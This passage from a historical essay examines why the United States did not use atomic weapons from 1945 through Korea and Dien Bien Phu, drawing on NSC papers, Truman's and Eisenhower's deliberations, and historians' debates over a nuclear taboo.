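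One member of the board, Admiral Ralph Ofstie, argued in a classified memorandum for a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, taught that destroying an enemy's bombers before they took off was a defensive act. These men mostly spoke to closed audiences. The two best-known public appeals came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. That August, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the administration disowned the speech. Anderson then recommended preventive war in a newspaper interview and said he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilization. The air force chief of staff removed him from his post.

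### Why nobody gave the order

The military case against preventive war was strong even for someone with no moral objection to it. If the bombs would not stop the Red Army, an American attack would first lead the Soviets to occupy the countries it was supposed to protect. The United States would then have to liberate Western Europe a second time and perhaps occupy Russia, with armed forces that it had cut from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.5 million in 1947. The Soviet Union's ability to occupy Western Europe thus served as a conventional deterrent. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's 1950 review of American strategy, still called it doubtful that an atomic blow would make Moscow seek terms or keep its troops out of Western Europe, even if it destroyed every target.

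They also objected that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive", because many Americans would doubt that the war was just or that their government had tried everything else first. They expected even more people in Western Europe to share these doubts, which would make it hard to build a decent international order after a victory. Like Paul's idea of self-deterrence, this argument combines moral and practical concerns. But the drafters objected to starting a war, so their argument would also have applied to a surprise attack with conventional bombs.

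Gentile also thinks that the American ideal of never attacking first kept preventive war from becoming official policy. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was projecting a later policy of deterrence onto years when the planners were thinking about how to win a war. That is fair about the planners, but it does not show that Truman himself was ever tempted by preventive war.

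Domestic politics also worked against an attack. Voters wanted soldiers home and taxes lower, and only Congress could declare war. A president probably could not have asked for a declaration against a recent ally that had not attacked anyone without also giving that ally warning. The matter also did not seem urgent, because American intelligence analysts thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Officials who might have favoured a last-minute attack did not know how little time was left.

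### Who should hold the bombs

By 1948 the armed forces had been asking for possession of the bombs for more than a year. The Atomic Energy Commission replied that the weapons were delicate and that the military had too little experience with them. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, kept a diary in which Truman repeatedly says that he never wants to order their use again. Wellerstein's account of the period centres on this diary. In the spring of 1948, after hearing about successful tests of more powerful designs, Truman remarked that they were enough to wipe out a good part of the world, but authorised further work because "until we are sure about peace, there's nothing else to do."

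The two sides met in Truman's office on 21 July 1948, about four weeks into the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. Forrestal argued that divided control would cause confusion in a surprise attack, that men who might have to use a weapon needed to handle it, and that the military could disperse the bombs for quicker delivery. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the air force, compared the bomb to a manufactured product that improves once salesmen hear customers' complaints. He also mentioned a Los Alamos scientist who did not think the country should use the bomb.

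Truman said he did not think the United States should use the bomb "unless we absolutely have to". "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," he said. It was for wiping out women, children and unarmed people, he added, and the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, objected that spending 98 per cent of the atomic energy budget on weapons made no sense if nobody was going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that the Atomic Energy Commission would keep the bombs.

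In July 1945 Truman had believed, or at least written, that the atomic bomb could strike a purely military target. Now he was saying that its very nature made it something other than a military weapon. Tannenwald calls this a constitutive effect, because Truman had put the bomb in a separate category before weighing any particular use of it. The source for these words is Lilienthal, who had an interest in the outcome and had flattered the president a few minutes earlier. Still, the decision to keep the bombs in civilian hands supports his account, which also fits what Truman had told his cabinet on 10 August 1945. Truman's exception for absolute necessity, however, is more typical of a tradition than of a taboo.

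### A policy of not deciding

Royall had asked in May for a formal policy on atomic war. He wrote that the military was planning on the assumption that it would use the bomb, but that he understood some people questioned this on moral grounds. He also asked who could order its use, and suggested that the Joint Chiefs might. The staff of the National Security Council answered in September with NSC 30. It recommended that the armed forces plan to use atomic weapons, that the president alone decide whether to use them, and that nobody make that decision in advance.

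Their reasons had little to do with restraint. The drafters thought the Soviet Union should never get "the slightest reason to believe" that the United States might hold back. They believed that Western Europeans felt safe largely because of the bomb, and that a public debate about its morality would frighten the Europeans and please Moscow. They were also uneasy about asking the American people a moral question before an emergency had made the danger plain. They evidently thought moral objections might gain support if people had time to consider them.

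Allen (1948), a State Department official, wrote in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs* that in a war the public might instead force a reluctant president to use the bomb, because it would not accept casualties that a shorter war could avoid. To these officials in 1948, allied and domestic opinion seemed more likely to push a president towards using the bomb once a war had begun, though it later became a reason for holding back.

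Truman tacitly approved NSC 30. A few days later, military leaders told him that storing bomb components in Britain would save ten days in an emergency. According to Wellerstein, Truman answered that he prayed he would never have to decide to use the bomb, but that nobody should doubt he would do so if necessary.

### Trying to use the monopoly without using the bomb

James Byrnes, Truman's first post-war secretary of state, hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to bargain with. Stimson wrote in his diary in early September 1945 that Byrnes was looking forward to having the bomb in his pocket at the first meeting of the Allied foreign ministers. The ministers met in London a week later to draft peace treaties with Germany's former allies, and Byrnes wanted more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, jokingly asked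 Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes answered that southerners carried their artillery there, and that if Molotov did not stop stalling, he would pull out a bomb and let him have it.

Molotov conceded nothing, and the conference broke up in early October without an agreement. In December Byrnes went to Moscow and accepted minor changes to the two governments. Byrnes never made an actual threat, so the London conference is weak evidence about what a threat would have achieved. It does suggest that the bomb's existence alone gave him little leverage. The bomb may have made Molotov more stubborn, because yielding would have looked like fear. A year after the conference, Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war, since there were not enough of them. Harmon's committee later reached much the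 same conclusion.

The other attempt came during the Berlin crisis. Soviet forces closed the land and water routes to the western half of the city in June 1948, and the United States and Britain began to supply it by air. In July Truman sent two groups of B-29s, about 60 aircraft, to bases in England. The air force had not modified these aircraft to carry atomic bombs and had sent none with them, but newspapers described them as atomic bombers.

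Forrestal's diary shows that officials wanted not only to frighten Stalin but also to impress the American public with the seriousness of the crisis and to get the British used to hosting the bombers while London was still willing. Stalin may have known that the threat was hollow, because the Soviet spy Donald Maclean worked on atomic matters at the British embassy in Washington. Stalin continued the blockade for ten months after the bombers arrived and lifted it in May 1949, when the airlift had made it pointless. The bombers may have been one reason he never attacked the transport planes, but he had other reasons to avoid a war. Political scientists cannot separate these causes by studying a single case, so they have since used statistics to look for patterns across many such threats.

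### The Baruch Plan

While some officials tried to take advantage of the monopoly, others proposed giving it up. In March 1946 a group under Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, recommended an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous operation in producing atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. They reasoned that inspectors alone could not tell a peaceful plant from a military one, but that if the authority ran all such plants, any plant that a country ran on its own would be a warning.

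Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, added penalties for violations. He told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June that punishment must be certain and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and discuss controls afterwards.

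Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to stop its bomb programme and let foreigners survey its mines and industry, while the Americans kept their bombs and knowledge for an unspecified period. A majority of the Security Council, most of whose members were friendly to Washington, could then have authorised punishment for violations. Gromyko's proposal required the Americans to disarm first, with no way to check what the Soviet Union, a closed country, was doing. On 30 December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. By May 1948 the commission had declared further talks pointless.

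Gentler terms would probably not have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and showed no sign of wanting to trade it away. But the Americans were not offering to renounce the bomb unconditionally either. NSC 30 cited the failure of the talks as a reason to refuse any limit on American use, and argued that the United States should restrain itself only as far as international control succeeded. That condition suggests the policy did not rest on a belief that atomic attack was wrong in itself.

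### Too weak or unwilling

In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), the political scientist George Quester examines why the United States did not exploit its position. He considers explanations ranging from the shortage of bombs and the Soviet hold over Europe to American moral and political habits. The shortage is the simplest explanation, and it is nearly sufficient for 1946 and 1947, because the United States could not credibly threaten to destroy a country as large as the Soviet Union with a dozen unassembled bombs.

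But the shortage was partly a choice. After the war, production slowed because of technical trouble at the plutonium reactors, the departure of scientists and the return to peacetime budgets. Once Truman's government made bombs a priority, the official count rose from 13 to 170 in two years. A government determined to keep its monopoly by force would have made them a priority in 1945. The delay shows that few people in authority wanted a war to keep the monopoly, but not whether they recoiled from the weapon or from aggression.

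The historian Marc Trachtenberg gives more weight to the military balance. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), he shows that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly widespread in the early nuclear age, and argues that American leaders became bolder or more cautious as they judged the balance to be moving for or against them. His article deals mainly with 1949 to 1954. Applied to the monopoly years, his argument would imply that the United States held back because it was militarily weak, and that more bombs should have made it less restrained. Events only partly support this. Calls for preventive war grew louder as the arsenal grew, but so did alarm about Soviet bombs, and Truman's administration punished the officials who made the calls in public.

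Pauly (2010), in *Containing the Atom*, studied the same generation of policymakers, especially the strategist Paul Nitze. He concludes that practical and reputational concerns led them to begin a tradition of non-use, by treating the bomb as a unique weapon and refusing to let the military control it. That explanation fits the documents better than a taboo does. Truman's revulsion was real, and it influenced institutions he created that outlasted him. But he approved plans for atomic attacks on dozens of cities, and he told his advisers that he would carry them out if war came, as they expected.

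A weak arsenal and the danger to Europe are enough to explain why the United States did not attack in the first years. As the arsenal grew, a norm against starting wars probably did more than any norm about atomic weapons to keep the United States from reconsidering. Until June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South, no one knew whether Truman would use the bomb in a war that someone else had started. The United States had about 300 bombs by then.

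## The Korean War under Truman, 1950–1951

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. At a meeting that evening, Truman asked General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, whether American planes could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg answered that they could, but only with atomic bombs. Truman ordered plans for such an attack in case the Soviet Union entered the war, and nobody objected, according to Roger Dingman's *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (1988).

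Over the next seven months the United States, leading a UN force under General Douglas MacArthur, came close to losing the war twice, first to North Korea and then to China, neither of which had atomic bombs.

### Bombers without complete bombs

On 7 July, with American troops in retreat, the director of the CIA proposed asking the United Nations to approve use of the atomic bomb. Truman declined to make such an open threat. Two days later the Joint Chiefs set aside a suggestion from their chairman, General Omar Bradley, to make atomic weapons available to MacArthur. They distrusted MacArthur's judgment, thought Europe mattered more than Korea, and doubted that the bomb would be decisive.

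Truman instead repeated his gesture from the Berlin blockade by sending B-29s to Britain, this time aircraft that could carry atomic bombs. General Curtis LeMay, who headed Strategic Air Command, wanted them to take every part of their bombs except the fissile cores needed for a nuclear explosion. This would shorten the time he needed to begin an atomic war against the Soviet Union. The Royal Air Force refused to accept the aircraft without a political decision. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, suspected a show of strength aimed at Moscow and disliked the idea, but his cabinet agreed on condition that both governments present the flight as routine. Truman approved the flight on 11 July.

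By the end of the month the North Koreans had pushed the American and South Korean forces back to a small area around the port of Pusan, and the CIA was reporting a Chinese build-up opposite Taiwan. On 30 July Truman approved sending ten more atomic-capable B-29s to Guam, again with bombs that lacked cores. The *New York Times* reported the deployment almost at once, probably after a leak from Dean Acheson, now secretary of state. One of the bombers crashed in California soon after take-off, killing the officer who was to command the force. The others returned to the United States before Chinese troops crossed the Yalu, the river between China and Korea. Dingman finds no proof that Beijing understood the deployment as a warning, and in August China moved some of its best units towards Korea anyway.

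Meanwhile, Truman's advisers were arguing about whether to actually use the bomb. Army planners wrote on 12 July that the bomb deterred enemies better unused than it would if it were used on a remote peninsula with inconclusive results. The State Department's Policy Planning Staff would consider using it only if the Soviet Union or China joined the war and the bomb promised decisive success. The officer who managed the stockpile thought the United States might need the bomb just to keep the North Koreans from pushing its forces into the sea.

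### The press conference of 30 November

In September MacArthur landed behind the North Korean army and routed it, and by late October his troops were approaching the Yalu and meeting the first Chinese soldiers. On 4 November Paul Nitze, director of the Policy Planning Staff, sent Acheson a memorandum, which Pauly summarises. Nitze thought an atomic bomb dropped on purely military targets might work and would kill few civilians, but he advised against it because of the worldwide reaction, which could leave the United States in a "disadvantageous moral position".

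Four days later, an official in the department's Far East bureau went further. He wrote that even if atomic bombs achieved exactly what conventional bombs could, the world would react quite differently, because it regarded the atomic bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Tannenwald quotes this as early evidence of a taboo. Both men were telling their superiors that other people thought the weapon was wrong and that the United States would suffer for using it, without saying that they thought it was wrong themselves.

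China attacked in great force in the last week of November and drove the UN armies back. When reporters asked Truman on 30 November what he would do, he said the government would take whatever steps the military situation required. Asked whether that included the atomic bomb, he replied that it included every weapon the country had. According to the transcript, *The President's News Conference* (Truman, 1950), he added that there had always been active consideration of its use. He then said, without being asked, that he did not want to see it used, because it was a terrible weapon that would kill innocent men, women and children who had nothing to do with the aggression.

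A few minutes later a reporter asked whether he meant military or civilian targets. Truman said the military would have to decide, and that the commander in the field would have charge of the weapons, "as he always has". In fact, the commander in the field, MacArthur, did not have charge of them. The White House issued a correction the same day, stating that only the president could authorise use of the bomb and that he had not done so. According to a newspaper report preserved by Papers Past, Truman's senior foreign policy advisers had asked for the correction because they feared people would think an atomic attack on China was imminent.

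Truman may have refused to rule out the bomb because, as Pauly suggests, he felt that denying he was considering it would weaken its deterrent effect on Moscow. That does not explain why he handed the decision to MacArthur, which was probably just a mistake. His remark about women and children is more revealing because it served no purpose at that moment. He had said much the same in private in 1945 and 1948, and now he said it in public while losing a war.

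### What Attlee asked for and what he got

Attlee announced within hours that he would fly to Washington, and the talks began on 4 December. He wanted the United States to promise to consult Britain before using the bomb. He also wanted tighter control over MacArthur and no full war with China, which would draw American troops away from Europe. The two governments had dropped their wartime agreement on mutual consent in January 1948, so Attlee had no right to demand consultation.

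Other allies had the same worries. In *Korea and the Atomic Bomb*, a memorandum of 3 December (Canada Declassified, 1950), Canada's foreign ministry wrote that soldiers saw the bomb as just another weapon but that it meant much more to the public. The ministry feared that using the bomb would split the Atlantic alliance and start a third world war. It also objected that this would waste the West's ultimate weapon "in an area of secondary importance".

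Early in the talks, on 4 December, the Joint Chiefs recommended telling Attlee that the United States had "no intention" of using atomic weapons in Korea unless it had to protect an evacuation of UN forces or prevent a major military disaster. On 7 December Truman went further and told Attlee privately that he would not use the bomb without consulting him. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman said that writing it down would not make a man's word any better. Acheson and other advisers were alarmed because Congress would not tolerate a foreign government sharing the president's authority, and they persuaded the two leaders to accept weaker language. In the final communiqué Truman expressed his hope that world conditions would never call for the bomb and his desire to keep Attlee informed of developments that might change the situation, but he did not promise the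 consultation Attlee had asked for.

The visit changed little in Korea. In Dingman's judgment, Truman and his senior advisers never seriously considered using atomic weapons in those first weeks of December. LeMay told Vandenberg that he was against using them. Truman was also determined not to let "the Limeys" share control of the war or the bomb. British pressure had a more lasting effect on the bombers in England, because the air force needed its bases there. In October 1951 the two governments agreed that any use of the bases in an emergency would be a joint decision.

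The allies' influence was greater before Attlee's visit. State Department officials had regarded damage to UN unity as a drawback of atomic use since mid-November. In January 1951 Stuart Symington, now head of the government's mobilisation planning board, told the National Security Council that the bomb was America's "political ace". Acheson answered that it was a political liability, and that threatening to use it would scare the allies to death without worrying the Soviets. Allied opinion gave Truman and Acheson good reasons for what they already preferred, and it would have made it harder for them to change their minds. But no document shows that Truman wanted to use the bomb and an ally stopped him.

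American voters did not demand restraint either. Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* cites a November 1951 poll in which a majority supported using atomic weapons in Korea.

### What MacArthur wanted

Wartime documents show MacArthur less eager to use atomic bombs than his reputation suggests. According to History News Network, for example, he implored Truman in late 1950 to approve as many as 50 of them. In July 1950 he did tell Vandenberg that he saw "a unique use for the atomic bomb" in cutting off Chinese troops if they entered Korea. But in early December, at the worst of the crisis, he thought the front was stabilising and advised putting off any atomic decision. In late January 1951 he refused even to consider a proposal to move atomic weapons forward to cover a retreat.

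On 24 December 1950, MacArthur sent Washington a list of targets that would have required 34 atomic bombs, but this was probably a plan for a wider war rather than a request to start one. Figures of 30 to 50 bombs come from a 1954 interview about how he would have won the war, which newspapers published after his death in 1964.

He did want to carry the war into China by air and sea, and that policy might have led to atomic use whether or not he asked for it. Dean Rusk, then assistant secretary of state for the Far East, recalled decades later that all-out war would have meant the mass destruction of Chinese cities, and that Americans would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations. Rusk also remembered that some advisers wanted to destroy a large dam on the Yalu. Vandenberg flew over it and dropped the biggest conventional bomb in the arsenal, which only scarred the surface. He reported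 that only an atomic bomb would break the dam, and Truman refused to use one.

If Rusk's memory was accurate, Truman refused to use an atomic weapon on the dam, a fixed target that conventional weapons had failed to destroy, so a lack of military utility cannot explain his refusal. But the dam stood on the Chinese border, and he had strong reasons besides moral ones not to start an atomic war there.

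### Nine bombs for the air force

In the spring of 1951 Truman gave the military custody of complete atomic bombs, which he had refused to do in 1948. On 6 April he called Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, to the White House. Truman told Dean that enemy planes were standing wingtip to wingtip on airfields in Manchuria, that Soviet submarines had gathered at Vladivostok, and that Soviet troops had moved south on the island of Sakhalin. He said the Soviet Union might be about to attack the UN forces from the air and cut them off from Japan. He had therefore decided to send bombers with complete weapons across the Pacific.

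Dean had reason to worry about what the air force might do with the nuclear bombs. Truman assured him that the transfer was not permission to drop them and that he did not want to waste them on inconclusive attacks in Korea. He also said he would consult a special committee of the National Security Council, which included Dean, before any use. Dean then arranged to transfer nine bombs.

Dingman doubts that the danger was as great as Truman made it sound. The intelligence reports of that week were less alarming, and the bombers soon received orders to wait on Guam instead of going on to Okinawa. He thinks domestic politics also played a large part. Truman was about to dismiss MacArthur for publicly challenging his policy, and the Joint Chiefs were reluctant to agree. Sending the bombs showed them that he objected to the general's behaviour, not to a forceful strategy. It also let Bradley argue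 that a president who might order an atomic attack needed a field commander he could trust. The chiefs agreed on 8 April, and Truman dismissed MacArthur on the 11th.

This is an inference from the timing, and Truman may simply have feared a Soviet attack. After China launched a new offensive in late April, he approved a second movement of atomic-capable aircraft. Washington also gave General Matthew Ridgway, MacArthur's successor, qualified authority to retaliate with atomic weapons against a major air attack from outside Korea. American aircraft photographed airfields in Manchuria and Shandong to choose targets. The air attack never came, and the bombers took their bombs home in late June, shortly before the two sides agreed to armistice talks. (Whether the deployment helped to bring those talks about is a separate question.)

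Ridgway's conditional authority was probably as close as Truman came to using the bomb after 1945. In a 1967 book, Ridgway called using nuclear weapons, except in retaliation or for the survival of the homeland, "the ultimate in immorality". He may already have thought so in 1951 and considered an atomic reply to a conventional air raid permissible retaliation. He never used the authority, so it is unknown how strictly he would have read his instructions.

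### Looking for a target

The strongest objection to using the bomb inside Korea was practical. The Joint Chiefs thought there were few good targets, since enemy troops were scattered through mountains and moved at night. They did not want to use scarce bombs in Asia that they might need in Europe. They also feared that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere.

*Tactical Employment of Atomic Weapons* (Rumbaugh, Green and colleagues, 1951), a March 1951 study by researchers working with MacArthur's command, tested the first of these objections on a real case. It examined the position of the Chinese 66th Army on the night of 25 November 1950, as China's great offensive was beginning. About 21,500 of the army's soldiers occupied eight square miles in and around the village of Taechon. The researchers calculated that a single 40-kiloton bomb, exploding about 3,500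 feet above the ground, would have killed or disabled around 15,000 of them. This estimate covered only soldiers, though the target included the village. Night was the best time to attack, because the soldiers would be moving about instead of sheltering in huts and foxholes. The bomb would have removed about a tenth of the Chinese forces facing the main American army.

The Americans learned where the 66th Army was because a Chinese captain deserted at half past five that morning. His full story took about fifteen hours to reach the American corps headquarters, which left roughly nine hours to deliver an atomic bomb before the troops took cover again. Rumbaugh and colleagues concluded that the air force could not have been sure of delivering one in time or of hitting the right place. The target's location also came almost entirely from the captain, who was wrong about the position of another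 Chinese army. The corps sent light bombers with fragmentation bombs. The researchers added that the Chinese would probably have stopped gathering in such numbers after one atomic attack, which would have left fewer targets for a second bomb but might also have allowed the UN offensive to continue.

The air force rehearsed atomic strikes in September and October 1951, in an exercise called Hudson Harbor. Single B-29s flew from Okinawa over North Korea and dropped dummy or conventional bombs, while staff on the ground practised preparing atomic weapons and directing the aircraft. According to Tannenwald, the exercise confirmed how hard it was to find large bodies of troops in time. By then the front had stopped moving and both armies were digging in, which added to the difficulty. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* from a 1953 meeting, General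 Lawton Collins, the army chief of staff, observed that the communists had dug in along 150 miles. He added that recent tests showed well-protected men could survive very close to an explosion.

Tannenwald does not accept the lack of targets as a purely military fact, because officers who favoured atomic use tended to see plenty of targets, while those who opposed it saw almost none. She also thinks the forces were unready partly because Truman had been reluctant to plan for atomic war after 1945. General James Gavin, who toured Korea in the autumn of 1950, believed that there had been several worthwhile targets that summer and that his superiors had lacked the "moral courage" to attack them. General Kenneth Nichols, who managed the military's side of the atomic programme, wanted to use the bomb partly to show that the United States would use any weapon it had, but he found each of the chiefs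 lukewarm.

She is right that such judgments were not neutral. But the Taechon study came from people looking for ways to make atomic weapons work, and even they could not promise to deliver a bomb in time. And Truman's reluctance was not the only reason preparations were slow after 1945.

The shortage of targets explains restraint only within Korea. China's airfields, railways and supply depots in Manchuria were fixed targets, and military leaders believed that attacking them would require atomic bombs. Any explanation of why Truman did not attack them has to consider how he expected the Soviet Union to respond.

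### The Soviet Union and the risk of a wider war

A year after the first Soviet test, the CIA believed that the Soviet Union could strike the United States only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships. Western Europe and Japan were much easier to reach. In February 1950 the Soviet Union had signed a treaty promising to help China if Japan or a state allied with Japan attacked it, and American bombers were flying to Korea from Japanese bases.

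In a memorandum printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, State Department analysts judged that the Kremlin accepted the risk of general war, with qualifications, but was not eager to fight. Moscow and Beijing had not reacted when UN troops crossed into North Korea, and had waited until they could present a counter-attack as self-defence. By that reasoning, an atomic attack on China would have given them the best possible justification for fighting.

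Tannenwald plays down the danger of war with the Soviet Union, because American leaders agreed that Stalin would not risk a world war before he was stronger. Burr, in his review for the Arms Control Association, objects that Truman relied above all on Acheson, who worried about escalation. The decisions of April 1951 support Burr. If Truman had been confident that the Soviet Union would stay out, he would have had much less reason to send nine atomic bombs across the Pacific, even allowing for his quarrel with MacArthur. His fear of a wider war kept him from attacking China, but it also led him to move the weapons closer and authorise their use under certain conditions.

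### Burning cities without atomic bombs

On 5 November 1950, the day after Nitze warned about America's moral position, MacArthur ordered his air force to destroy every factory, city and village between the front and the Yalu. One group of B-29s attacked supply and transport targets almost every night, according to Smithsonian Magazine. SourceWatch's *Bombing of North Korea 1950-1953* recounts that American aircraft dropped incendiaries on cities, towns and villages, and attacked major dams in May 1953. By the end of the war, the bombing had destroyed most of North Korea's cities.

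Truman could have stopped the firebombing and did not. So either his concern for innocent women and children was not a general rule against killing them, or he applied it only to the atomic bomb. This may be an example of the permissive effect that Tannenwald describes. But habit explains the firebombing just as well, because American commanders had burned cities in 1945, before anyone felt revulsion at the atomic bomb, and many of the same officers were still serving. The raids also made the bomb less useful by destroying most of the large targets in North Korea.

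### Four historians' explanations

Tannenwald sees Korea as the war in which the taboo began to matter, mostly because using the bomb would have been politically damaging, but also because Truman himself abhorred it. Dingman pays more attention to what Truman did with atomic weapons than to why he never dropped one in Korea. In his account, Truman and Acheson experimented with the bomb as a diplomatic tool and found that moving it quietly gained them more than talking about it. Rosemary Foot's *The Wrong War* (1985), which examines why the fighting did not spread, stresses divisions within the American government, allied objections and estimates of what Moscow would do. In *To Avert Impending Disaster*, the military historian Conrad Crane traces the war plans and finds officers who regarded atomic weapons chiefly as a last resort if the army faced destruction.

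Foot's and Crane's accounts explain the decisions of 1950 and 1951 better than a taboo does, because officials were weighing consequences in most of the documents. Tannenwald's best evidence for a taboo concerns Truman himself. But when Truman looked back on the pressure to bomb Chinese cities, he wrote that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people, and immediately added that he could not order a third world war. He does not seem to have separated the two reasons, and historians cannot separate them either.

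The exception that the Joint Chiefs wrote for Attlee is harder to reconcile with a taboo. They were prepared to recommend using the bomb to save a retreating army, the kind of emergency Truman had left room for in 1948. In December 1950 many officials expected to evacuate Korea. Ridgway, who took over the American ground forces at the end of that month, stopped the retreat in January with conventional weapons.

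## Eisenhower, Indochina and the Taiwan Strait, 1953–1958

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the Korean War was deadlocked and the United States had roughly a thousand nuclear weapons. Truman's generals had worried about wasting scarce bombs, but the growing stockpile was weakening that objection. Neither Eisenhower nor his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, shared Truman's view that the bomb was something other than a military weapon.

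### A "false distinction"

On 11 February 1953 General Bradley told the National Security Council that communist forces were massing around Kaesong, an area of about 28 square miles that both sides had agreed to leave alone during the armistice talks. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Eisenhower suggested considering tactical atomic weapons there because the area was a good target. Bradley thought it unwise to mention this to allies yet. Dulles complained that the Soviet Union had set atomic weapons apart from all others, and he wanted to break down this "false distinction". Eisenhower added that if allies objected to using the weapons, he might ask them for three or more divisions to drive the communists back instead.

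He returned to the idea on 31 March, at a meeting with civilian consultants. He admitted that Korea offered few good tactical targets, but thought atomic weapons would be worth using if they brought a substantial victory and a new line across the narrow waist of the peninsula. One consultant, Deane Malott, wanted to use "a couple" of them. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records Eisenhower's answer that perhaps they should, but that the effect on allies would be very serious because they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war with the Soviet Union. He and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" would somehow have to be destroyed. Dulles conceded that world opinion ruled out using an atomic bomb for the time being.

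The two men's complaints are good evidence that a taboo existed and got in their way, since they had no reason to invent an obstacle to their own policy. But the allies, as Eisenhower described them, objected because they feared becoming a battlefield, and people can have that fear without thinking nuclear weapons are immoral.

In another discussion of Korea that year, minutes published by the Office of the Historian show Eisenhower suggesting that atomic weapons might be cheaper than conventional ones. In May the council agreed that if the United States had to widen the war, it would attack China by air and sea, and the Joint Chiefs expected to use atomic weapons. Eisenhower's great anxiety was that Soviet aircraft would then bomb Japan's almost undefended cities. The armistice of 27 July came before he had to decide. (Historians disagree about whether American threats hastened it.)

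### NSC 162/2

On 30 October 1953 Eisenhower approved NSC 162/2, a secret statement of basic policy by the National Security Council (1953). The policy was meant to hold back the Soviet Union without ruining the American economy. The government had run a deficit of $9.4 billion that year, and nuclear weapons cost less than large armies. Paragraph 39b said that if hostilities began, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions".

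Much of the rest of the paper described conditions that would make this policy harder to carry out. It predicted that once both sides had plenty of nuclear weapons, each would be reluctant to start a general war. American bombers needed foreign bases, and therefore the consent of allies who already feared that American policy in Asia would drag them into war. The paper listed "racial feelings" and anti-colonialism among the sources of resentment against the West in uncommitted countries. It also named Indochina and Formosa (Taiwan) as so important that an attack on them would probably compel the United States to respond with force. The council prohibited disclosure of paragraph 39b without its further consideration.

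The State and Defense departments soon disagreed about what the paragraph meant. Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, argued that it allowed the military to plan on having nuclear weapons but was not an advance decision to use them. In a limited war, the president would first have to consider whether using them would widen the fighting, lose allies or make the enemy more likely to attack cities. Their use would be virtually automatic in only a few cases, such as an "atomic Pearl Harbor". In January 1954 Eisenhower confirmed that he would decide case by case in limited hostilities. The new policy thus left him about as free to decide whether to use the bomb as NSC 30 had left Truman.

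In Bermuda in December 1953, Eisenhower and Dulles told the British and French that they proposed to use atomic weapons if the communists broke the Korean truce. They met what Dulles called "very stubborn resistance", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 174th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). Prime Minister Winston Churchill predicted worldwide revulsion if the United States used the weapons first, and said the British feared Soviet retaliation against their own cities. Dulles concluded that American thinking was several years ahead of the rest of the free world. But in his last talk with Eisenhower, Churchill seemed less troubled by the plan to use the weapons than by the prospect of an announcement. Eisenhower summed up Churchill's view as plan to use them if necessary, but do not talk about it.

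### Dien Bien Phu

French paratroopers occupied Dien Bien Phu, a remote valley in north-western Vietnam, in November 1953. They hoped to draw the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement, into open battle. The Viet Minh hauled artillery into the surrounding hills, and in March 1954 they besieged the garrison and shelled its airfield until the French could bring in supplies only by parachute.

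French and American officers drew up Operation Vulture, a plan for about 60 B-29s from the Philippines to bomb the besiegers with conventional explosives, escorted by fighters from American carriers. Admiral Arthur Radford, Bradley's successor as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favoured an air strike. On 1 April Eisenhower told two newspaper executives over lunch that he might have to send carrier aircraft. His press secretary, Hagerty, recorded him as saying, "Of course, if we did, we'd have to deny it forever" (*Hagerty Diary, April 1, 1954*).

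A Pentagon study group also concluded that three tactical atomic weapons, properly used, would be enough to smash the Viet Minh effort at Dien Bien Phu, according to a letter by Beigel (1982) in the *New York Review of Books*. Radford had the finding passed to Dulles in early April. The State Department official who delivered it warned that if Washington asked for French approval, the story would leak and cause an outcry in parliaments across the free world.

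Three bombs might have saved the garrison without winning the war in Indochina. The army staff calculated that beating the Viet Minh would take seven army divisions and one marine division, or 275,000 men including support troops, according to the Miller Center's *America's Vietnam*. The staff also concluded that atomic weapons would not reduce the number of ground troops needed.

On 3 April Dulles and Radford asked eight congressional leaders for support, but did not ask them to approve an atomic attack. The legislators did not want another land war in Asia like Korea, where Americans had done most of the fighting. They made their support conditional on allies joining in, above all Britain, and on France promising Indochina independence and staying in the war.

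The British refused in late April. Churchill told Radford that his people cared little about distant jungles, but they knew that there was an American bomber base in eastern England and that war with China might bring Soviet hydrogen bombs down on them. Soviet deterrence partly protected the Viet Minh, who had no nuclear weapons, because Moscow could threaten an ally whose support Washington needed.

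It is unclear how much these refusals changed. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *United States Debate over Intervention at Dien Bien Phu* notes that scholars still cannot tell whether Eisenhower wanted to intervene and was blocked, or set conditions he expected others to reject so that they would take the blame. The garrison fell on 7 May.

### Did Dulles offer France two bombs?

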